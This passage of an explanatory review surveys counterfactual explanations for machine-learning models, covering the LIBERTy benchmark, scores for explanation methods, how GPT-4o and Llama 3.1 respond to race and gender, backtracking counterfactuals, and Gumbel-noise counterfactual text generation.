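| Interview with a nurse | No violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence | Gender, age, race, department, license, seniority, years as a nurse | 1,317 |
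| Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, including fever and facial pain | 932 |
| Personal statement from a CV | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Gender, race, age, education, social class, experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

Each concept has an equation. In the CV dataset, for example,

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + u

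rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Women count as 0 and men as 1, the three age groups as 0 to 2, and the four racial groups as 0 to 3. For a Black woman aged 33 to 44, the sum in parentheses is 1. If her u is 0.8, the result is 1.2, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. If she had been a man, the same u would have given 1.6, which rounds to a master's. The change can then continue through the equation for work experience, which depends on education, and through others that follow.

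GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns the concept values into a text. It runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next word and adds no randomness of its own. Given only the concept values, it would write the same bland statement for everyone who shared them. Toker and colleagues therefore also give it a persona, with details such as the applicant's motivation and a family anecdote, and a template, which is an outline taken from a real personal statement. They treat both as noise, record them along with every u, and reuse them all when they generate the counterfactual.

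In one pair, a 41-year-old woman applies for a job in digital marketing, and the intervention changes her social class from low to medium. Both statements mention her nine years of experience and the family dinner she interrupted to explain a new testing strategy. In another pair, changing a nurse from a man to a woman also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender affects department in the causal model.

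The second pair also contains a difference that no equation requires. The man first trained as a registered nurse and then chose to work as a practical nurse, while the woman trained as a practical nurse from the start. By Toker and colleagues' definition, this difference is part of the effect of gender because GPT-4o is part of the artificial world, though a reader would probably call it an accident of the writing.

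Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for how convincing they were, and could find or infer 94 percent of the concept values, but only 85 percent in the CVs. If GPT-4o leaves a concept out of both versions of a text, a model cannot respond to it, and the measured effect will be too small.

### Scoring an explanation

Toker and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Suppose the correct effects of two changes to a CV, and the effects that an explanation method estimates, are as follows:

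| Change | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree, correct | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Master's degree, estimated | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Certificate, correct | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Certificate, estimated | −0.12 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

The error distance is the average of three measures. The first is the straight-line distance between the correct and estimated lists, which is 0.14 for the master's degree. The second compares only their directions and is 0 here, because the estimate is exactly half the correct effect for every class. The third compares only their sizes and is also 0.14, so the error distance is 0.09.

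Order-faithfulness measures whether the method ranks the two changes correctly. Subtracting the certificate's correct effects from the degree's gives −0.15, −0.03 and +0.18 for the three classes. Doing the same with the estimated effects gives +0.02, −0.10 and +0.08. The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. This measure suits methods that score concepts on their own scale. Random signs would score about 0.5, but a method that often estimates no effect can score lower, because a difference of zero matches neither sign.

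Gat and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful only if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this condition on average, while methods that use only observed data can fail if there is a hidden common cause. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce, on average, the same predictions as the real intervention. This assumption has to be tested when a language model writes the counterfactuals.

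### Matching overtakes the language model

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. Three had been trained on the artificial data (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5), while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 received only instructions. The table shows seven of the methods, with Gat and colleagues' results on CEBaB for comparison. The eighth, which combines TCAV with a scheme for dividing credit among concepts, explains only a model's general behavior.

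| Method | Error on LIBERTy | Order-faithfulness on LIBERTy | Error on CEBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match texts using an encoder trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Match on predicted probabilities of the concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Match on exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Match texts using a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Match texts using a general language encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
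| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal activity | 0.65 | 0.46 | Not tested |

(The last method was tested only on the medical posts. The two studies explained different models and used different numbers of matches, so the rankings are easier to compare than the scores.)

An encoder converts a text into a list of numbers, and matching looks for texts with similar lists. The best method uses a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the label, such as the quality of the applicant. Its lead is largest when the model being explained is also DeBERTa, with an error of 0.16 against 0.34 for the next-best method. For GPT-4o, the errors are 0.48 and 0.52. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from the encoder's similarity to the model being explained. For GPT-4o's assessments of CVs, rewriting had a smaller error than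 this method, 0.43 against 0.50, although it was slightly worse at ranking the changes.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the two datasets were made. On CEBaB, the language model has to imitate a person editing a short review, which it does well. On LIBERTy, it has to reproduce the effects of equations it hasn't been given. When asked to change the male nurse to a woman, it has no information indicating that the nurse should also move to intensive care. A matched text comes from the same dataset, so it reflects how the equations relate the concepts.

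This is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't fit the medical posts well. Five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom, so a rewrite usually has to change only one symptom. Yet rewriting did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote both the correct counterfactuals and the texts available for matching, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did the rewriting, so some of the difference may be due to style. Having GPT-4o do the rewriting would test this.

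The wording of the prompt mattered less. The main tests used a prompt that specified which concepts Gemini had to keep the same and which might change as a consequence. Toker and colleagues describe it as the best of the four prompts they tried on the CVs, but in their table, a prompt that only listed all the concepts and mentioned that some may need adjusting does slightly better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57. Matching with the trained encoder had an average error of 0.28 for the same three models, so the choice of prompt does not change the ranking.

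The explanation also does not show why the trained encoder worked on another dataset when a similar encoder did no better than random matching on CEBaB. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The method based on TCAV also did poorly at ranking concepts by their overall effect. Depending on the dataset, it put 33 to 45 percent of pairs in the right order, which is worse than the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing. The trained encoder got 78 to 88 percent right.

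### How GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 responded to race and gender

Because LIBERTy supplies the counterfactual texts, an investigator can also use it to study the models directly. Toker and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes in a model's class probabilities, which gives a sensitivity between 0 and 2. The last column shows how strongly the concept affects the true label according to the equations:

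| Dataset and concept | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs, race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| CVs, gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| CVs, education | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.36 |
| Nurses, race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Nurses, gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Nurses, department | 1.20 | 0.23 | 1.23 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that the two models respond little to demographic concepts and suggest that their developers trained them to avoid bias, but the evidence for this is mixed. Llama 3.1 responds weakly to everything in the nurse interviews, including the department, so its low figures for race and gender don't show that it treats those concepts differently. GPT-4o responds more strongly to a nurse's race than the equations do. Neither model was trained on the artificial data, so there is no reason to expect either to reproduce the effects invented for that data.

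These figures are also total effects. In the CV dataset, race and gender affect an applicant's quality only through education and its consequences, so GPT-4o's sensitivity of 0.42 to race may come partly or wholly from the change in the applicant's education. In the nurse interviews, race affects the department, which strongly affects GPT-4o's predictions. Testing whether a model treats equally qualified applicants differently because of race would require measuring the direct effect.

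Both models date from 2024, so the results say little about the language models in use in late 2026.

### Testing abduction

LIBERTy does not test inferring the noise, the step that makes structural counterfactuals difficult, because Toker and colleagues recorded the noise when they created each text. An investigator with a real CV has no such record and would have to infer it.

The woman with the bachelor's degree had a u of 0.8, but any value from 0.1 to 1.1 would have given her the same degree. If she had been a man, she would have needed a u of at least 0.7 for a master's. Someone who knows the equation but sees only her CV would therefore put the probability of a master's at roughly 30 percent. LIBERTy uses her actual u of 0.8, so in its counterfactual she certainly has one.

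None of the eight methods receives the equations or attempts this calculation, so the results do not show how well the approach of Bjøru and colleagues would work. A researcher could use the dataset to test this by giving a method the equations and the text, hiding the recorded noise, and checking whether the counterfactuals it gives a 30 percent probability are correct 30 percent of the time.

The equations are simplifications. For example, they treat race as a number from 0 to 3, so each step along an arbitrary scale adds the same amount of education. Toker and colleagues reply that this does not matter, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model it explains, not to society. This is a good defense of the individual scores, since a model's response to a pair of texts is a fact about the model, however the texts were produced. The argument is weaker for the ranking of methods,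 which changed completely between CEBaB and LIBERTy and could change again with different equations.

### Do people understand these explanations?

An explanation can be correct and still be useless to its reader. No published study appears to have tested whether people understand or use structural counterfactuals about concepts. Such studies are rare for explanation methods in general. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found that only 128 (0.7 percent) reported a study with people. For images, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that tested counterfactual explanations on users.

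Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) provide the closest evidence in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, which differ in leg position. The network also relied on the animals' color and the blocks' shape, but hardly at all on the background. The researchers recruited 240 people to judge which of five attributes mattered to the network. One group saw counterfactual pictures that gradually changed the network's prediction. Another saw highlighted image regions that an algorithm had grouped into unnamed concepts. A third saw only ordinary pictures sorted by the network's output.

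| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct about color | Correct about background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pictures | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Unnamed concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The overall difference between the counterfactuals and the sorted pictures was not statistically significant. The counterfactuals helped people notice the color, but they also altered the background very slightly, and some people concluded that the background mattered. The group that saw concepts scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

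These counterfactuals used no causal model and their concepts had no names, so the results may not carry over to structural counterfactuals. Viewers could still make a mistake like the one about the background. If a structural counterfactual makes a face older, it may also add gray hair and glasses because age affects them, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network relies on all three. A sentence naming the change might prevent this, but nobody seems to have tested it.

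Other studies have found small or uneven benefits. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study in which people learned to predict blood alcohol levels with the help of different explanations. They then correctly predicted 63.6 percent of new cases after counterfactual explanations, 61.4 percent after causal ones and 59.0 percent after none. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found no significant gain in understanding from ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative value, but a significant gain from counterfactuals that give a range of values. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that people generally understood a model's concept-based outputs, but those who intervened on the concepts gave lower ratings for understanding and noticed more inconsistencies.

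Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with language models. Kenny and colleagues repeated five human studies with 14 language models and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. Agreement was generally positive but uneven. In a study where doctors and other health workers used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models leaned toward the human ranking, but only five did so reliably.

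A language model's scores can be wrong and still rank explanations correctly, as long as they are wrong by about the same amount for each explanation. That is hard to achieve when the explanations differ as little as they did in the alcohol study, where scoring causal explanations 3 points too high and counterfactual ones correctly would put the two in the wrong order. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a more basic problem. It examines tests in which a language model receives an explanation and has to predict another model's outputs, which it can sometimes do without using the explanation. For example, if it already knows how to classify the texts, it would predict most of the outputs correctly even if the explanation were useless.

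## Should the noise be held fixed?

Structural counterfactuals assume that changing a concept would have left this case's noise as it was. In the loan example, the bank approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000, and balance = 0.3 × salary + u, where u is the noise. This applicant had a u of $2,500 and would have reached exactly $225,000 on a salary of $85,000. An investigator who doesn't know u can only use the average balance for that salary, $25,500, which gives a total of $212,500 and a refusal. That is the right answer for a typical person who earns $85,000, but this applicant would have been approved.

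A counterfactual has to change the equations or the noise, because if both stay the same, so do all the concepts. The usual method changes an equation by intervening on a concept. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2023) formalizes the alternative, which keeps every equation and changes the noise.

An example from Pearl illustrates the difference between an intervention and a backtracking counterfactual. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had not shot? An intervention stops only that rifleman, so the second one still shoots and the prisoner dies. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the rules that the riflemen obey the captain and the captain obeys the court. The first rifleman could then have held his fire only if the court had not ordered the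 execution, in which case nobody would have shot and the prisoner would have lived.

### Choosing the new noise

Backtracking rarely gives a unique answer by itself, because different changes in the noise can produce the same new value. Suppose we ask whether the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, had had a balance of $28,000. The extra $3,000 could come from u, from a higher salary, or from both:

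| Source of the extra $3,000 | Salary | u | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u only | $75,000 | $5,500 | $215,000 | Refused |
| Half from each | $80,000 | $4,000 | $220,000 | Refused |
| Salary only | $85,000 | $2,500 | $225,000 | Approved |

The first row gives the same result as an intervention on the balance. To choose among the rows, or to average over them, the investigator needs a rule for how likely each new set of noise values u* is, given the actual values u. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this rule the backtracking conditional. One version is

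P(u* given u) ∝ exp(−d(u*, u))

where d is a distance, so noise close to the actual noise is more likely. If the salary and u are equally free to add to the balance, the most likely result is the middle row. If people's salaries are much more stable than their other reasons for saving, it is close to the first row.

The investigator first infers the actual and the new noise together from the observed facts and the counterfactual value, then sums over the possible values of the actual noise, and finally uses the original equations to compute everything else. Someone has to choose the backtracking conditional, because it does not come from data.

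### Gray hair both ways

Would a young woman without gray hair have been old if her hair had been gray? An intervention that makes her hair gray leaves her young, so the probability that she would have been old is 0. Backtracking keeps the equation that links age to hair, so it allows only two kinds of gray-haired woman: an old one whose hair grays with age or is always gray, and a young one whose hair is always gray. The second kind is very rare, since only 0.1 percent of women in the model always have gray hair.

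Suppose again that half of all women are old. Von Kügelgen and colleagues take a backtracking conditional from Lucas and Kemp that keeps each noise term unchanged with probability s and otherwise redraws it from the population. If s is 0, nothing about the actual woman matters, and the probability that she would have been old is 98.7 percent, the same as for any woman seen to have gray hair. As s approaches 1, the probability falls only to 97.4 percent.

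A different conditional can reverse the answer. Suppose the investigator changes as few noise terms as possible, ignoring how rare the new values are. About 93 percent of young women without gray hair never go gray. For them, the only single change that produces gray hair is a switch to "always gray", which leaves them young. The probability that the woman would have been old is then about 7 percent. This rule is hard to defend because it treats a one-in-a-thousand kind of hair as no less likely than any other, but the equations and the data do not rule it out.

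The two approaches would also give different explanations of the age classifier. In Bjøru and colleagues' results, adding gray hair changed the output from "young" to "old" much less often than making people old did. If they had used backtracking with one of Lucas and Kemp's conditionals, most of their gray-haired pictures would have shown old people. Adding gray hair would then probably have changed the output about as often as making people old did, and an investigator could not have told whether the classifier relied on hair.

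### Which questions suit which method

Holding the noise fixed suits questions about the effects of a change, such as whether the network would have classified this woman as old if she had dyed her hair gray, or whether the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had borrowed $3,000 from a relative. Someone could make either change without altering its usual causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that advice on how to get a better decision needs interventions.

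Backtracking suits questions about what would have had to be different. A doctor might ask whether a patient would have been free of infection if the X-ray had been clear, and a loan officer might ask what salary to expect from someone with a balance of $28,000. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think it may also help people who want to understand or contest a decision. Such a person would start from the decision they did not get and ask which facts would most likely have led to it. This resembles a nearest-input search, except that a causal model determines which changes count as small.

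Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge. It depends only on which concept values each set of noise values produces, and causal models with different arrows can produce the same values from the same noise. If two concepts always have the same value, the answers are the same whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or a hidden factor causes both, so backtracking cannot reveal which concept is the cause. It also gives no answer when the equations rule out the combination of values in question, such as one rifleman shooting without the other when both always obey orders.

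People use both kinds of reasoning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which most participants did not backtrack when asked directly about a counterfactual's effects, but backtracked more often when asked about its causes. A reader who sees "if she had had gray hair" may therefore imagine an older woman. Writing "if she had had gray hair at her present age" would remove the ambiguity.

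### Backtracking with image generators

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, apply the idea to pictures. Their system, DeepBC, uses neural networks as the equations and solves

minimize Σ over i of d(uᵢ*, uᵢ), so that the new noise gives the requested value

The first test of DeepBC used handwritten digits in which stroke thickness affects brightness. When asked for a brighter digit, DeepBC also made the strokes thicker, since thick digits are usually bright. An intervention left the thickness unchanged and produced thin, bright digits unlike any in the data. When asked for a thicker digit, the two methods agreed, because thickness has no causes in the model that could have changed.

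In the causal model for CelebA, age and gender affect both beards and baldness. To show what would have been different if an elderly woman had had a beard, DeepBC changed her gender, kept her age, and then made her balder, because old men are often bald. In another picture, it removed a man's beard and changed almost nothing else. Many men have no beard, so changing the beard's own noise was enough, and the result looked much like an intervention.

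Kladny and colleagues also compared methods on 500 randomly chosen changes to these four attributes. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in noise | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.374 |
| DeepBC | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.301 |
| DeepBC with a wrong causal graph | 0.690 | 0.504 | 0.311 |
| Nearest-input search on images | 0.852 | 1.286 | 0.153 |
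| Nearest-input search on attributes | 1.778 | 2.304 | 0.984 |

(For interventions, the middle column treats the forced value as a change in that concept's own noise.)

DeepBC changes the noise least, but it is designed to search for the smallest such change. Its lead over interventions also depends on the table's use of squared differences. With absolute differences, the scores are almost equal, at 0.310 and 0.314. Interventions change the attributes least, and the search on images gives the most plausible attributes. The comparison therefore cannot show which kind of counterfactual an explanation should use.

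DeepBC also differs from the other methods here in that it explains how a person's attributes relate to one another. Bjøru and colleagues, for example, explain the output of a separate classifier. One could add the classifier to DeepBC as one more equation, but Kladny and colleagues do not do this in their main experiments.

### A black box that answers at random

The age classifier always gives the same output for the same photograph, but a language model's output usually varies even when the prompt is the same. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and LIBERTy avoided this randomness by setting it to zero. At any higher temperature, the draw is another source of noise, and an investigator has to decide whether to carry it over to the altered prompt.

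Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do carry it over. Their method replaces the usual random draw with an equation:

chosen token = the token t with the largest log p(t) + g(t)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and g(t) is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This procedure, called the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with probability exactly p(t). To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change the text, recalculate the model's probabilities, and reuse the original values of g.

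Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 on the real prompt and 0.3 on an altered one, and that it actually said yes. With only two possible answers, the Gumbel-max trick is equivalent to drawing one number between 0 and 1 and answering "yes" if it is below the probability of "yes". Since the model said yes, the number was below 0.6. Half of the numbers below 0.6 are also below 0.3, so the probability of "yes" on the altered prompt is 0.5. Running the model again with fresh noise gives 0.3:

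| Original answer | "Yes" on the altered prompt, fresh noise | "Yes" on the altered prompt, shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (60% of runs) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| No (40% of runs) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two methods give the same results for the model's behavior over many runs and differ only on the single run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes how shared Gumbel noise always raises the probability of the token the model originally produced.

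Shared noise makes it easier to see what a change did. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, and then changed her name to Maeve. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With shared noise, it matched the original through the next sentence and the opening of the one after it, then diverged, so even the name had some influence. In another test, the model invented 114 people with occupations and incomes. The men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed each person's sex and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

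Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use the same equation to ask what an edited model would have written. They infer a distribution for the noise from the text, which is a true abduction step, so they do not need a record of the noise. In one test they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome. Of the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder became a pope. With fresh noise, such details would have varied even without the edit, making it harder to attribute the differences to the edit.

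But Gumbel noise is only one of many ways to draw tokens with the right probabilities. The two percentages here are the same as in the cheekbones example, so other equations could again give any answer from 0 to 0.5. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is not unique and justify it mainly by its long use in models of human decisions.

### Running the model again

Beckers (2026) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that an investigator can simply run the model on the altered prompt. On this view, the correct answer in the example is 0.3.

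Beckers points out that the designers of a language model specify its probabilities and treat the method of drawing tokens as a technical detail. On a real computer, the "random" numbers come from a formula that may start from something like the time of day. If that formula were part of the model, the answer to a counterfactual question could depend on when someone ran the program. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by substituting their own way of drawing tokens, but Beckers objects that they then assume the replacement leaves the model itself unchanged.

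He proposes a nondeterministic causal model, in which each variable has a probability distribution given its causes and no noise term. An observed outcome shows only what happened under the actual causes. If the causes are different, the outcome follows the model's original probabilities given those new causes. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt requires a new draw of every token. This gives a unique answer without assumptions about the noise, and it works for commercial models whose sampling method an investigator cannot see or change.

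This does not undermine abduction for concepts. Beckers considers Pearl's method appropriate when randomness reflects our ignorance of settled facts. The noise for gray hair represents such facts, including a person's genes, which would have been the same at another age. He regards a language model's random draw as pure chance. An investigator can therefore hold the concept noise fixed while drawing new noise for the black box.

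Beckers also argues that shared noise hinders explanation. A counterfactual explanation looks for a small change in the input that leads to a very different output, and shared noise keeps the output closer to the original. In the example, the altered prompt changes the answer to "no" with probability 0.7 if the investigator reruns the model, but only 0.5 with shared noise. An investigator who presents only changes that work with probability at least 0.6 would therefore exclude this one under shared noise.

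The main defense of this pull is counterfactual stability, which allows a new answer to replace the original only if the new answer's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. If "yes" goes from 0.6 to 0.7, a model that said yes must still say yes. Beckers shows how to impose this rule without Gumbel noise, by excluding the answers it forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the others. When "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the rule excludes nothing and his method still gives 0.3, so the increase to 0.5 comes from the Gumbel equation, not from stability.

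Stability does matter when a change has no effect. Suppose someone adds a space to the prompt and the probability of "yes" remains 0.6. Rerunning the model gives "no" 40 percent of the time, so someone could wrongly conclude that the space would have changed the answer with probability 0.4. In Beckers's more extreme example, a model chooses evenly among 1,000 answers whatever the prompt, so a rerun almost always gives a different answer even though the prompt makes no difference. With stability, the answer stays the same.

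For short answers, the investigator can avoid the problem by comparing probabilities instead of single answers. The altered prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.3, while the extra space leaves it unchanged. This difference in probability is the individual causal concept effect, and it requires no assumption about how the model draws its tokens. Comparing probabilities is less practical for long texts, because any exact wording is extremely unlikely and two runs on the same prompt can differ in almost every sentence. For long texts, shared noise helps the investigator find the differences that a change produced, as long as the investigator does not present the result as the only text the model could have written.
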